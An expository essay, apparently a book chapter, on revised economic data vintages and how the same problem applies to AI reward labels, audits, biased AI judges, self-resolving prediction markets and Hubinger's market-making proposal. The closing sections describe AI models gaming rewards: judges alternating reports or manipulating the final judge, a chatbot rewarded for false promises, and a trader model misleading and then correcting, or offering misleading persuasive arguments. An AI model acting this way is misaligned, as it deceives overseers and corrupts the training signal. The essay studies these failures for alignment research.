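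Croushore and Stark's *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* describes a collection of such vintages for the main US economic statistics, including real GDP vintages back to 1965. The Philadelphia Fed updates the current version, the *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, every month. It also offers separate files of first, second and third releases for some series.

ALFRED, an archive at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, stores each value with the dates when it was current. Researchers can use these dates to reconstruct the figures available on a given day. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, used the archive to count revisions since 2000 and found that, for a typical month, it held about 13 versions of the employment figure but only about two of the unemployment rate. The oldest version in an archive is not always the first one published. Ahmed (2026) warns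 in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* that a series may enter the archive after statisticians have already revised it many times.

### Why the newest vintage makes poor training data

A forecaster who wants to predict next quarter's growth from this quarter's usually downloads the latest vintage of the data and fits a line to it. Nearly all the figures in that vintage are old and heavily revised, but the figure the forecaster then puts into the equation is newly released. Kishor and Koenig, quoted by Clements and Galvão, compare this to building a cider press for apples and then feeding it oranges.

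An invented example shows how fitting a forecast to revised figures can make it less accurate on fresh ones. Suppose quarterly growth, measured from its average, has a variance of 1, and 60% of it carries over to the next quarter. First figures also contain unrelated noise with a variance of 1, which later revisions remove. A line fitted to revised figures has a slope of 0.6. But only half the variance in first figures comes from actual growth, so the best slope for them is 0.3. Applying the slope of 0.6 to first figures gives an average squared error of 1.00, which is no better than predicting average growth every time. A slope of 0.3 reduces the error to 0.82. Fitting the line to first figures gives this slope even if nobody knows how noisy they are. The attenuated slope is right here because the equation's future inputs will be just as noisy, although attenuation is usually a bias to remove.

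Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001) argue in *The Use and Abuse of “Real-Time” Data in Economic Forecasting* that the inputs for each past date should be the figures available on that date, even if better ones exist now. They also argue that a forecaster who wants to predict the final growth figure should often use the first one as the training label.

Let x be the inputs as they stood at the time, p the first official growth figure and y the final one. Suppose that

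y = αx + w

where w is whatever x can't predict. Since y = p + r, the first figure follows p = αx + ω, where ω = w − r. Koenig and colleagues assume that the statisticians know everything in x and use it well, so that revisions are news. The revision is then unrelated to x and to p, and fitting p to x gives the same α, on average, as fitting y to x. The scatter around the line is smaller, however:

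Var(w) = Var(ω) + Var(r)

Nobody could have predicted r from x, so for the purpose of estimating α it is only scatter. Training on first figures removes it.

They tested this by predicting each quarter's real GDP growth from monthly changes in employment, industrial production and retail sales. They forecast the 32 quarters from 1990 to 1997, refitting the equation each time with the figures available at that point, and compared the forecasts with GDP growth as published in January 1999. The table shows root mean square errors in percentage points.

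| Growth figures used as labels | Figures used as inputs | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| First release | As they stood at the time | 1.40 |
| Latest available | As they stood at the time | 1.62 |
| Latest available | Latest available | 1.71 |

The last row shows the conventional method. The consensus forecast in the Blue Chip survey of professionals had an error of 1.48, so a simple equation did about as well as the professionals when Koenig and colleagues trained it on the right vintages.

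The squared error fell by a third, from 2.92 to 1.96, and about two-thirds of that gain came from changing the labels. The labels mattered this much because the equation had 15 slopes and only 40 to 71 quarters to estimate them from. The earlier formula for the error added by scatter, σ²k/(N − k − 1), predicts a gain of about 0.45 from the labels, and the actual gain was 0.66. With thousands of examples, the benefit would almost disappear. For an equation with a single input, Koenig and colleagues calculate that first-release labels reduce the expected squared error by 6.5% with 20 quarters of data and by 0.7% with 200.

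Their own test came close to rejecting their assumption about the statisticians. When they tried to predict the revisions from the first GDP figure and the monthly data together, the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

The assumption that the statisticians know everything in x matters more for AI. In the earlier example, the overseer's best guess of a program's quality is a + s/2, where a is its clarity and s is an impression of its security b. If the student sees only a and s, it should learn exactly this guess. First judgments match the guess exactly, while audited labels scatter around it with a variance of 0.5. But a student that can see b learns from first judgments to give security half its proper weight, and only audited labels will correct this. The advice to train on first releases therefore suits a model that has no more information than its overseer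 had, but it can do lasting harm when the model has more.

The rule about inputs holds for both kinds of model. A reward model that will score code on the day someone writes it shouldn't train on bug reports from the following month, even though they make the old examples more informative. Koenig and colleagues give an extreme case in which x is useless for predicting y. If the revisions to x and y are related, x and y will still appear related in the revised data, and the forecaster will include x as an input.

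### Which version to score against

The vintage also affects how good a forecaster appears to be. Researchers often test a method on past dates using only data for earlier periods, but they take the figures from today's vintage. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, call this pseudo real time and warn that it may exaggerate accuracy. *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001) reports that errors can look deceptively small with the latest data.

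Revised data can also make a method look worse than it is. When Koenig and colleagues used January 1999 figures throughout, the equation's error was 1.86, but the same equation trained on first releases had an error of 1.40 under realistic conditions. A researcher who saw only the revised data would have rejected a good method.

Scoring a forecast also requires choosing which published figure counts as the right answer. If revisions are unpredictable, the best forecast of the first figure is also the best forecast of every later one. Scoring against the first figure is then just as fair on average and depends less on luck. When Koenig and colleagues scored their forecasts against the first official GDP figure, the error fell from 1.40 to 0.78, and the ranking of the methods they compared did not change.

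If revisions are predictable, the two targets call for different forecasts. Suppose a forecaster expects statisticians to announce growth of 2% and later raise it to 3%. Aiming at the first figure means forecasting 2%, and aiming at the later one means forecasting 3%. Clements (2017), in *Do forecasters target first or later releases of national accounts data?*, uses this difference to infer what forecasters are aiming at:

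first figure − forecast = α + β × (later figure − first figure) + error

β is 0 for a forecaster who aims at the first figure and approaches −1 for one who aims at the later figure, because that forecaster misses the first figure by the expected revision. The method uses only the part of the revision that was predictable before the first release, since a forecaster couldn't have allowed for the rest.

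Clements applied it to 129 quarterly surveys of US forecasters. The median forecasts gave only weak evidence that forecasters were putting weight on figures after the first release, and only for consumer spending. Between 14% and 30% of individual forecasters appeared to put some weight on later figures for each of the five statistics except GDP growth. These estimates are imprecise because revisions were very hard to predict. The published version, Clements (2019), reports such evidence only for consumer spending and the GDP deflator, a measure of prices.

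Forecasters may therefore disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. The same could happen with raters, if one scores how good an answer looks today and another scores how well they expect it to hold up. Neither is making a mistake, but the average of their scores doesn't measure either quality, so the rating instructions should specify the date or evidence that raters are meant to anticipate.

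### New information or a new definition

In the GDP triangle, the figure for the end of 2012 rose by 13.7% in the third quarter of 2013. This was mostly because the Bureau of Economic Analysis had changed what the figure measured, not because it had better data. It had begun to value output at 2009 prices instead of 2005 prices, and to count research and development as investment.

Comparing the first quarter of 2013 in the new vintage with the previous quarter in the old one gives quarterly growth of 14.0%. Growth was 0.62% within the old vintage and 0.29% within the new one. Clements and Galvão recommend calculating growth within a single vintage, which removes a pure change of scale. The remaining difference of 0.33 percentage points could reflect better data, the broader definition or both, and the triangle alone doesn't show which.

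Agyekum and Obese may have run into this problem. They compared eight methods of forecasting US inflation, four of which used machine learning, on revised data and on data as it stood at the time. Accuracy hardly differed between the two datasets, but one method, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, relied on different inputs. With revised data, the most influential of its nine inputs was inflation in the PCE index, which measures the prices of what consumers buy. That input's average effect on the forecast was 0.78 points, compared with 0.04 with real-time data. Agyekum and Obese conclude that the reliance on PCE inflation was largely a product of hindsight.

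Changes of base year are another possible explanation. In their data, the first and final figures differ by up to 11 points for annual PCE inflation and up to 15 for GDP growth, too much for ordinary corrections. Moving the base year forward raises real GDP, because it values output at higher prices, and lowers a price index. Growth calculated across such a change is too high for GDP and too low for prices, so later revisions should be negative for GDP and positive for prices. The average revisions fit this pattern, at −1.8 points for GDP and +1.4 for prices. Agyekum and Obese used annual growth rates to avoid such breaks, but this works only if both years come from the same vintage. If theirs did not, the units of real-time PCE inflation kept changing, and that was a good reason for the model not to use it.

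A lab that rewrites its rating guidelines does something similar. Suppose a reviewer gives a medical answer 6 out of 10, and a later study contradicts one of its claims. In the meantime the lab has adopted guidelines that penalise false claims more heavily. Rating the answer under every combination gives these invented scores:

| | Evidence at the first review | Evidence after the study |
|---|---|---|
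| Old guidelines | 6 | 5 |
| New guidelines | 6 | 2 |

The total revision is −4, from 6 to 2. Under the old guidelines, the study accounts for 1 point of the fall, and the change of guidelines accounts for the other 3. Under the new guidelines, the study accounts for all 4. No single split is correct, because the new guidelines give the same evidence more weight. A lab that had stored only the 6 and the 2 could not tell whether its reviewer had missed something, the facts had changed, or the standard had changed.

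Koenig and colleagues discuss the equivalent problem for GDP. Ideally, a forecaster would apply the newest accounting method to the source data available at each past date. A more practical option is to let the forecasting equation shift on the date the method changed. For ratings, someone would ideally rescore the original evidence under the new guidelines. It is easier to give the reward model the guideline version as an input, and to set that input to the current version when scoring new work. Comparisons between two responses rated under the same guidelines are safer than scores, since a general rise or fall in scores cancels out.

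Statisticians keep revising some figures for decades. Clements repeats an example from Croushore about US residential investment in the third quarter of 1976. Statisticians first put its annual growth rate below 3%, later raised it to almost 16%, and by 2009 had it at about −5%. A researcher who treated either earlier estimate as final would have had the sign wrong.

Ahmed therefore proposes models that forecast the first published figure and the figure in force a fixed time later (180 days by default), without reference to a final value. The later figure could serve as a training label only once that time had passed. The proposal builds on Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model pretrained on many series, and adds each figure's revision history to its inputs.

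Ahmed has not yet tested this design with Chronos-2 or real economic data. In tests on artificial data, a simple linear model predicted the 180-day figure with an average error of 1.23 when given the revision history and 1.01 when given only current values. With the history, it probably had too many inputs for the few examples it could learn from. A model built to assume that errors shrink as figures age did best, at 0.92. Clements and Galvão similarly report that, on real US growth and inflation data, elaborate models of the revision process did not outperform simply training on lightly revised figures.

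The fixed date makes the proposal useful to a lab. A final judgment may never arrive, but a developer can look up "the judgment in force 180 days after the first, under version 3 of the guidelines".

### Labels that mature

Some labels change in one direction, on a fairly regular schedule. An advertiser wants to know which clicks lead to purchases, but a customer may buy days after clicking, and until then the record shows "no purchase". Waiting a month for every label would leave the advertiser with an outdated model, while training immediately would teach the model that recent clicks are worth less than they are.

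Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*, dealt with this by modelling the delay. Let q be the chance that a click ever leads to a purchase, and let purchases arrive after an exponentially distributed delay with rate λ. A purchase d days after the click then has likelihood qλe^(−λd). A click that has produced nothing after t days has likelihood

1 − q + qe^(−λt)

where 1 − q covers customers who will never buy and the rest covers those who have not bought yet. The model estimates q and λ together, each as a function of what the advertiser knows about the customer and the advertisement, by choosing the values that make the whole record most probable.

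Suppose 20% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase, after an average of five days. Five days after a click, only 12.6% have done so. A model trained on the labels at that point would put the purchase rate more than a third too low. The chance that one of the remaining customers will still buy is

qe^(−λt) / (1 − q + qe^(−λt)) = 0.074/0.874 = 8.4%

so the model treats each of these records as mostly, but not entirely, a "no".

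Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR Prediction*, describe a way to train without estimating the delay. Every example enters training immediately as a "no". If the customer responds later, a second copy enters as a "yes", and the first stays where it is. With a true rate of q, there are q "yes" copies for every 1 + q examples, so the model learns b = q/(1 + q). Solving for q gives

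q = b / (1 − b)

For q = 0.2, the model learns 1/6, and the formula converts this back to 0.2. The method works only if the late copies arrive before the true rate has changed much.

Approvals of AI work can mature in the same way. Code counts as sound until someone finds a bug, and a factual answer stands until someone refutes it. If reviewers never reject sound work by mistake, the true positive rate is 1, and the false positive rate is the share of faulty work that nobody has caught yet. The correction for yes-or-no labels then needs a separate rate for each age:

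corrected label = (p − FPR) / (1 − FPR)

Suppose half the remaining faults come to light each month. On the first day FPR is 1, so an approval carries no information. After one month FPR is 0.5, and the corrected label is 1 for code with no reported bug and −1 for code with a reported bug. After two months FPR is 0.25, and the labels are 1 and −0.33. In both months the labels for faulty code average 0, as they should.

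Both versions depend on an assumption about the faults that take longest to appear. A customer who will buy in two years looks the same today as one who never will, and only the assumed distribution of delays distinguishes them. Purchases are at least recorded automatically, whereas a subtle security flaw is found only if someone looks for it, so the delay depends on how much attention the code gets. Popular code may appear worse than neglected code simply because more people have examined it.

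### What to store with a rating

A lab might keep checking old approvals and overturn some of them. The triangle below uses invented figures to show the share of each month's work that still counts as approved.

| Work written in | January records | February records | March records | April records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| February | | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| March | | | 80% | 70% |
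| April | | | | 80% |

The diagonal shows that nothing changed, but someone who downloaded the ratings in April would see approval rise from 60% to 80% and might think the AI had improved. A reward model trained on the April records would make the same mistake if it could recognise newer work by its style. It would learn to prefer April's style to January's only because reviewers had had less time to find fault with the April work.

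To avoid this, a lab can add each new judgment to the record without deleting the old one. Recording the following details would allow most of the tests and corrections described so far.

| Detail to store | Its use |
|---|---|
| Date of the rating, and the model version that wrote the output | Comparing labels of the same age |
| The evidence the rater saw, as it stood at the time | Rating again under new guidelines, and keeping later facts out of the inputs |
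| Guideline version | Separating a new standard from new evidence |
| The rater's identity and stated confidence | Testing each rater's revisions for predictability |
| Every later rating, with its date and the reason for the change | Estimating how much of a revision is news |
| Why someone checked the rating again | Telling random audits from responses to complaints |
| Training runs that used the rating | Finding the models that a revision affects |

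A lab can't count on reconstructing these details later. Raters forget what they knew when they gave a rating, and a web page they consulted may have changed. Asking an AI judge for the judgment it would have made last year is also unreliable. Ahmed points out that restricting a model's inputs to old data doesn't remove what it learned in its original training, which may include later revisions. The same applies to a language model that has read how events turned out.

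The stored evidence often includes private conversations that users may want deleted. A lab that deletes a conversation can still keep the dates, scores and guideline version, which are enough to measure revisions but not to rate the work again.

### When a reward changes after training

Most individual revisions need no repair, because provisional labels do no lasting harm where revisions average zero across outputs the model treats as similar. Lasting harm can occur where the revisions for a group of similar outputs average well above or below zero, and finding these groups requires the stored versions of each judgment.

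Once a model has learned from such a group, changing the number in the database doesn't change the model. A simplified case shows why the effect is hard to reverse. Suppose a chatbot can either answer honestly or make a false promise, and let π be the chance of a false promise. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with a step size of 1, a false promise that earns a reward R changes the log-odds of further false promises by

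R(1 − π)

Suppose π, the chance of a false promise, starts at 50%. An overseer gives one false promise a reward of 1, which raises the log-odds by 0.5 and π to 62%. The overseer later discovers the mistake and revises the reward to 0, so r = −1. If the developer trains on the same reply again with a reward of −1, the log-odds fall by only 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. This lowers π to 53%, so about a quarter of the original increase remains.

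The longer the mistake continues, the less this kind of correction achieves. If repeated rewards have raised π to 99%, penalising one old reply lowers the log-odds by 0.01, a fiftieth of what the first reward added. Training on new replies with a corrected reward model is also slow, because its average effect is proportional to π(1 − π), which has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.01.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this weakness. Training on an example of the honest reply lowers the log-odds of a false promise by π, which is 0.99 in the entrenched case, so one good example lowers them about as much as 99 penalties. A real language model chooses among far more than two replies, so these ratios are only a guide, but they suggest that a reviewer who overturns a rating should also write down a better answer.

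The most thorough repair is to return to a copy of the model saved before the faulty rewards and repeat the training with revised ones. This also removes indirect effects, which no adjustment to the old examples can do. Once a chatbot has learned to make false promises, it writes different replies, and those replies shape the rest of its training. However, the developer loses all the training done since that copy was saved, including whatever it taught the model correctly. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o within about a day because it still had the old version and the faulty update was recent. If a judgment is revised a year later, several newer models may have been built on the affected one, and the developer will probably have to combine a corrected reward model with new examples of good answers instead.

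## Rewarding agreement with a later judgment

A developer who knew how an overseer would revise each judgment could reward the model correctly from the start. Waiting for the revision is rarely practical, because a careful second look can take hours and an outcome can take years to appear. Researchers have proposed several ways to reward agreement with the later judgment while collecting few or no later judgments.

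### Auditing a random sample

Suppose an overseer has scored 10,000 answers and a developer wants to know their true average score. The developer picks 400 answers at random, has an expert check each one thoroughly, and computes

estimate = average p over all 10,000 answers + average r over the 400 audited ones

If the overseer is half a point too generous, the audited revisions will average about −0.5 and remove the excess. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) develops this idea for provisional labels from machine-learning models and extends it from averages to other quantities, such as the slope of a fitted line.

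Both averages contribute sampling error. Suppose the provisional scores have a standard deviation of 1, the revisions have one of 0.5, and the revisions are news. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, is then √(1/10,000 + 0.25/400) = 0.027. The audits alone would give √(1.25/400) = 0.056, because under news the true scores have a variance of 1 + 0.25. Reaching 0.027 with audits alone would take about 1,700 of them. A developer who treated all 10,000 provisional scores as true would calculate a standard error of 0.010, which is far too low. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who plan studies this way collect too little data.

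The provisional scores can also do harm. As *PPI++* (2023) points out, inaccurate ones can make the combined estimate less precise than the audits alone. The remedy is to multiply every provisional score by a weight λ:

estimate = average of λp over all answers + average of (y − λp) over the audited ones

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that such an estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the provisional scores are biased. The best λ here is the slope of a line that predicts y from p. That slope equals 1 + β, where β is the slope from the test for predictable revisions. The table gives standard errors for the same 10,000 scores and 400 audits.

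| Revisions | Variance of r | Audits alone | Full weight (λ = 1) | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.25 | 0.056 | 0.027 | 0.027 (λ = 1) |
| Noise | 0.25 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.023 (λ = 0.75) |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.022 (λ = 0.25) |

Giving the provisional scores full weight always helps if revisions are news, but if they are noise, it helps only when the noise has a smaller variance than the truth.

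The developer also has to decide how many audits to buy. When revisions are news, the most precise use of a fixed budget is

audits per provisional score = (standard deviation of r / standard deviation of p) × √(cost of a score / cost of an audit)

The developer should audit about one answer in six if an audit costs ten times as much as a provisional score, and one in 20 if it costs 100 times as much.

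For training, the reward has to be right for each kind of output, not just on average. If the 10,000 answers fall into 20 equally common kinds, each kind gets about 20 audits and its standard error is 0.12. The developer could easily miss a kind that the overseer overrates by 0.1, and training could then push the model toward answers of that kind. Some decisions, such as Li and Cai's choice of weights for several supervisors, need fewer audits.

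An auditor who shares the overseer's error will not correct it. Suppose both overrate a fifth of the answers by one point because they believe the same myth. The estimate is then 0.2 points too high, more than seven times the calculated standard error of 0.027. Auditing all 10,000 answers would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

### Training on a mixture of labels

Developers can build the same correction into training. Many already use an AI judge instead of people for most comparisons, and Liu and colleagues report that this can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost. But AI judges have known biases, such as favouring answers that are longer, shown first, or written by models similar to themselves.

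Adding some human labels to the pile does little about this. If 10,000 AI labels share a bias and a developer adds 400 unbiased human ones, the average label keeps 96% of the bias. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead use the human labels to measure the bias and subtract it. Their starting point is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their corrected loss is

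average loss on AI labels − average of (loss on the AI label − loss on the human label)

The second average covers only the pairs of responses that people have labelled. This is the audit estimate with the training loss in place of the score.

The correction is zero on every pair where the human and the AI judge agree. On the other pairs, the DPO formula implies that the two losses differ by exactly the strength of the model's preference between the two responses. The correction therefore pushes equally hard towards the human's choice however strongly the model already favours it. A model flexible enough to memorise the disputed pairs could lower its loss without limit and learn nothing general from them, so the method needs either many human labels or some constraint on the model.

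The human-labelled responses may also come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. Xia and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to pairs that resemble the AI-labelled data. If the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses is twice as likely as the other model to produce each response in a pair, the pair gets a weight of four. The probability of a long text is a product over all its words, so these weights can become extreme and leave the correction dependent on a handful of pairs. In experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, this method and a second one that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model came close to training on human labels throughout.

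In an earlier study, Mallen and Belrose found that a plain mixture of weak and good labels can work when the good labels come last. They trained Llama-3-8B on a small model's labels and then on correct ones. As before, a weak label cost $0.10 and a good one $1. The table gives the best mixture for several budgets, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
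|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, nine in ten labels were weak, but they cost only about half the money. The model learned what the task was from the weak labels and was then corrected using the good ones.

More capable models needed fewer labels. On a broad test of knowledge, 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3-8B's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about the minimum number of examples that OpenAI's training service would accept, although Mallen and Belrose caution that the service may have its own optimisations. If the trend has continued since these 2024 models, the best mixture for a current model contains a larger share of good labels. The trend applies to knowledge that the model already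 has, so a developer who wants to teach it an unfamiliar standard may still need many examples.

Mallen and Belrose also tried spending the expensive labels on the examples where the model was least confident after the first stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257 but made no difference at larger budgets. The method can't find mistakes that the model learned from the weak labels and makes confidently. To use labels chosen this way in the audit estimate, a developer would first have to adjust for each example's chance of selection.

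### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

If a quick judgment often predicts a careful one, a developer can train a model to predict the careful judgment and use the prediction as the reward. As with hindsight simulation, a model then supplies the later judgment. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried to build a dataset for this. Their example is a student looking for video lectures. Clicks and likes show which lectures seem useful at first, but the student would rather have the opinion of someone who has spent five hours checking the sources.

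Volunteers answered two kinds of question. In one, they estimated which of two quantities was larger without looking anything up, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the other, they could search the web to decide whether a politician's claim was true. Each person stated a probability three times. For the estimation questions they had 15 seconds, then another 60 and another 180. For the political claims the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. This produced about 18,600 judgments on 2,379 estimation questions and 8,000 on 1,769 political claims.

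The algorithms had to predict a particular person's slow judgment. To imitate a developer who can collect only a few slow judgments, Evans and colleagues hid most of them during training. They also hid most of that person's quick judgments on the test questions, so the algorithms had to rely largely on other people's judgments. The table gives the average squared error of a simple regression, which was among the best methods.

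| Method | Estimation | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with all slow judgments | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Regression with about 10% of them | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| Regression with about 3% of them | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Average slow judgment, given the right answer | 0.111 | 0.112 |

With only 3% of the slow judgments, the regression kept 60–70% of its advantage over always predicting 50%. But that advantage was small, and Evans and colleagues consider the dataset unsuitable for testing such methods. Fast and slow judgments were too similar, differences between people were hard to tell from chance, and there were too few questions for the algorithms of 2018 to learn anything from the wording. Current language models can read a claim and research it, so they could probably do much better.

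The last row of the table shows how well a method could predict people's answers from the truth alone. On the estimation questions, the regression with all the slow judgments predicted better than this, without being given the truth. Other people's answers show how hard a question is and which wrong answer is tempting. A system trained to predict slow judgments will therefore learn the mistakes that people still make after thinking for several minutes. If people make the same mistakes in fast and slow judgments, the system will predict those mistakes with particular confidence.

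More time doesn't always improve a judgment either. *Predicting Slow Judgment* (Evans, 2017) describes a pilot study in which 250 paid participants per task had up to 320 seconds for estimates and 540 for political claims. The average of the quickest judgments favoured the right answer on 59% of estimation questions and 56% of political claims, rising to 79% and 65% for the slowest judgments. But people also became much more confident, and on political claims their confidence grew faster than their accuracy and their squared error tended to rise. A developer who rewarded agreement with the slow probabilities for those claims would have been using a worse target by that measure.

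Even a good prediction can fail once a developer optimises for it. According to the slides, training on quick signals may do well at first but "will ultimately diverge" from slow judgments. Suppose lectures that score one point higher on a quick rating score 0.6 points higher on a slow, careful one, because lecturers who polish their slides also tend to check their facts. If lecturers then improve only their slides and the quick rating rises by one point, a model that learned this pattern will predict a slow rating 0.6 points higher, but the actual slow rating will stay the same.

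Audits can catch this if the developer takes them from new lectures, where the actual slow ratings would average 0.6 below the predictions. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two ideas. They train a model on the few expensive labels, use it to fill in the missing ones, and then correct the result for the model's errors. The simplest way is to train on some of the expensive labels and measure the errors on the rest, but that leaves fewer labels for each step. They found that their method consistently gave more precise results than this simpler approach.

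### Scoring each judge against the last one

Some questions will never have a final answer. For these, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes asking a series of judges for a probability and rewarding the earlier ones according to the last one's answer. The judges could be people or AI models.

Each judge sees all the earlier reports, adds some private evidence and states a probability. After every report, the process ends with a small fixed probability. Let q be a judge's report, q′ the report just before it and z the last report of all. The judge's payment is

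z ln(q/q′) + (1 − z) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′))

A judge who raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.17 if the last report is 0.8 and loses 0.17 if it is 0.4. Judges therefore gain by moving the probability closer to the last report. The last few judges receive a flat fee instead.

The last judge's report is the reference because that judge has seen all the others and so has the most information. If judges make the best use of their information, later revisions reflect only new information, so each judge's own belief is the best forecast of the last report. Since the formula is linear in z, only the average value of z matters to a judge who can't influence it. An honest judge therefore earns as much on average as if the truth eventually came out, and the payment depends less on luck.

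But judges can influence the last report, because the last judge reads theirs. Suppose a judge believes 0.7, the previous report was 0.5, and the last judge will copy whatever this judge reports. This judge then earns 0.08 by honestly reporting 0.7, but 0.49 by falsely reporting 0.95. Hiding the report from the last judge would create a different problem. The earlier judge would expect the last judge, who lacks this evidence, to stay closer to the starting probability, and would hedge in that direction.

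Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by putting distance between each judge and the last one. If at least k others report after a judge, their evidence largely washes out any lie. This is why the last k judges receive a flat fee. The judge's influence on the expected last report is at most

¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)^k

Here η is the smallest probability of any piece of evidence, and δ measures how informative the evidence is. We can use this formula to calculate how many later judges would keep the influence below one percentage point. If each judge's evidence points the right way 90% of the time, 11 are enough. At 80% it takes 21, and at 60% it takes 149. The method therefore suits questions on which many people each know something useful. It would require a very large number of judges for a task that nobody judges much better than chance.

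Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no judge gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof makes five assumptions:

- the judges are rational and care only about their average payment;
- they start from the same beliefs about how the evidence relates to the truth;
- different evidence always leads to different beliefs, so others can infer it from a report;
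- once the truth is given, one judge's evidence reveals nothing further about another's;
- every judge's evidence is at least somewhat informative, and none is overwhelming.

A shared error breaks the fourth assumption. Suppose ten judges read the same test log, which points to the right answer 80% of the time. The log justifies odds of 4 to 1. If each judge treats the earlier reports as independent evidence, the odds multiply to 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1. When the log is wrong, the judges become almost certain of the wrong answer and are rewarded for agreeing on it. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to make the same mistake.

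Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. All the judges could repeat the same number regardless of their evidence, but everyone after the first would then get no reward, because nobody would improve on the previous report. A variant that uses the judge a fixed, even number of places later as the reference has a more serious flaw. Judges can alternate between 0 and 1, so that each report is the opposite of the previous one and matches the reference exactly, for which the formula gives an infinite reward. AI judges trained on such a reward might well discover this. Using the same last judge as the reference for everyone removes the flaw.

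Some judges may also care about the verdict itself. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), a blog post, argues that if M of N traders manipulate in the same direction, they have an M/N chance of distorting the final rewards. The post considers this a concern, but better than a market that settles at its own price, where a manipulator can just push the price. The true risk is probably higher than M/N, because honest judges in the model take any plausible earlier report at face value, so false reports may already have misled an honest last judge.

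Unlike an open market, a developer can use trusted judges as a defence. Srinivasan and colleagues note that an organiser with k trusted judges can place them at the end. For AI training, these could be auditors who know the subject and have no stake in the result. This would bring back the cost of auditing, but the developer could audit only a random selection of questions, as long as the earlier judges couldn't tell which ones.

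Srinivasan and colleagues have not tested their payment rule on people or models. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving information markets* (2020) gives some evidence for simpler markets that settle without an outside event. Their prices correlated more strongly with those of otherwise identical ordinary markets than the prices of randomly paired markets did with each other. This correlation doesn't show that either kind of market was accurate, or that traders with something to gain would have been honest.

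### Predicting the overseer's final view

A series of judges may stop before anyone thinks of the decisive argument. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training a second model to look for it. The first model, the market maker, predicts what the overseer will conclude. The second, the trader, looks for an argument that would change that prediction.

For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows:

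1. The market maker states the probability that the overseer will eventually answer yes.
2. The trader writes an argument meant to move that probability as far as possible in either direction.
3. The market maker reads the argument and makes a new prediction.
4. The two models repeat this until the predictions stop changing or they reach a limit.
5. The overseer reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

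Training rewards the market maker for making each prediction close to the overseer's final probability. It rewards the trader for the size of the change each argument causes. The developer then discards the trader and uses the market maker.

Suppose the question is whether a program is secure. The market maker starts at 80%, then drops to 30% when the trader points out that one function doesn't check its input. The trader then shows that another function has already checked the same input, and the prediction rises to 75%. If no further argument changes the prediction and the overseer agrees, the market maker learns that it should have predicted about 75% from the start. If its predictions keep moving in a foreseeable direction, it can reduce its loss by moving sooner, like the forecasters in Nordhaus's tests.

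Hubinger hopes that training will reach a point where no argument moves the prediction. The market maker's first answer would then be the view the overseer would reach after hearing every relevant argument. The reward would target the overseer's best-informed y, even though the overseer had fully judged only a limited number of questions.

This works only if the trader is short-sighted. If it maximised its total reward, it could first mislead the market maker, then correct the error, and be rewarded for both changes. Hubinger's own worry is that it would release information in small pieces. He therefore wants to reward each argument only for its immediate effect, which resembles the restriction in MONA. He also wants to check that neither model has learned to plan further ahead, but the tools for this were unproven when he wrote.

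### When the persuasive argument is the wrong one

The trader's reward depends on how far an argument moves the prediction, whether or not the argument is sound. One commenter on the proposal imagined an overseer who has to judge the sum of 100 numbers. The trader shows two of them, 20 and 30, and says it picked them at random, which suggests a total of 2,500. In fact they are two of the largest numbers, and the true total is about 1,000.

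Hubinger accepts that an overseer may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. He answers that the trader can also earn a reward by exposing an earlier lie, and that it could question a saved copy of itself from the moment it wrote the lie. If lies are always exposed, they don't affect the final answer, and the trader has no reason to tell them. This works only if the overseer finds the exposure as convincing as the lie and has time to consider it.

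Sometimes there is too much evidence for the overseer to inspect. In another of the commenter's examples, an overseer estimates how many of a large number of coins landed heads, but can inspect only one at a time. Say there are 100 coins, 60 of them heads, and time to inspect ten. The overseer counts every unseen coin as half a head, so it estimates 55 heads if the trader reveals ten heads, and 45 if the trader reveals ten tails. The market maker may have enough information to answer 60, but it earns more by answering 55 or 45, depending on which coins it predicts the trader will reveal. Checking for lies wouldn't help, because the trader shows each coin as it actually landed.

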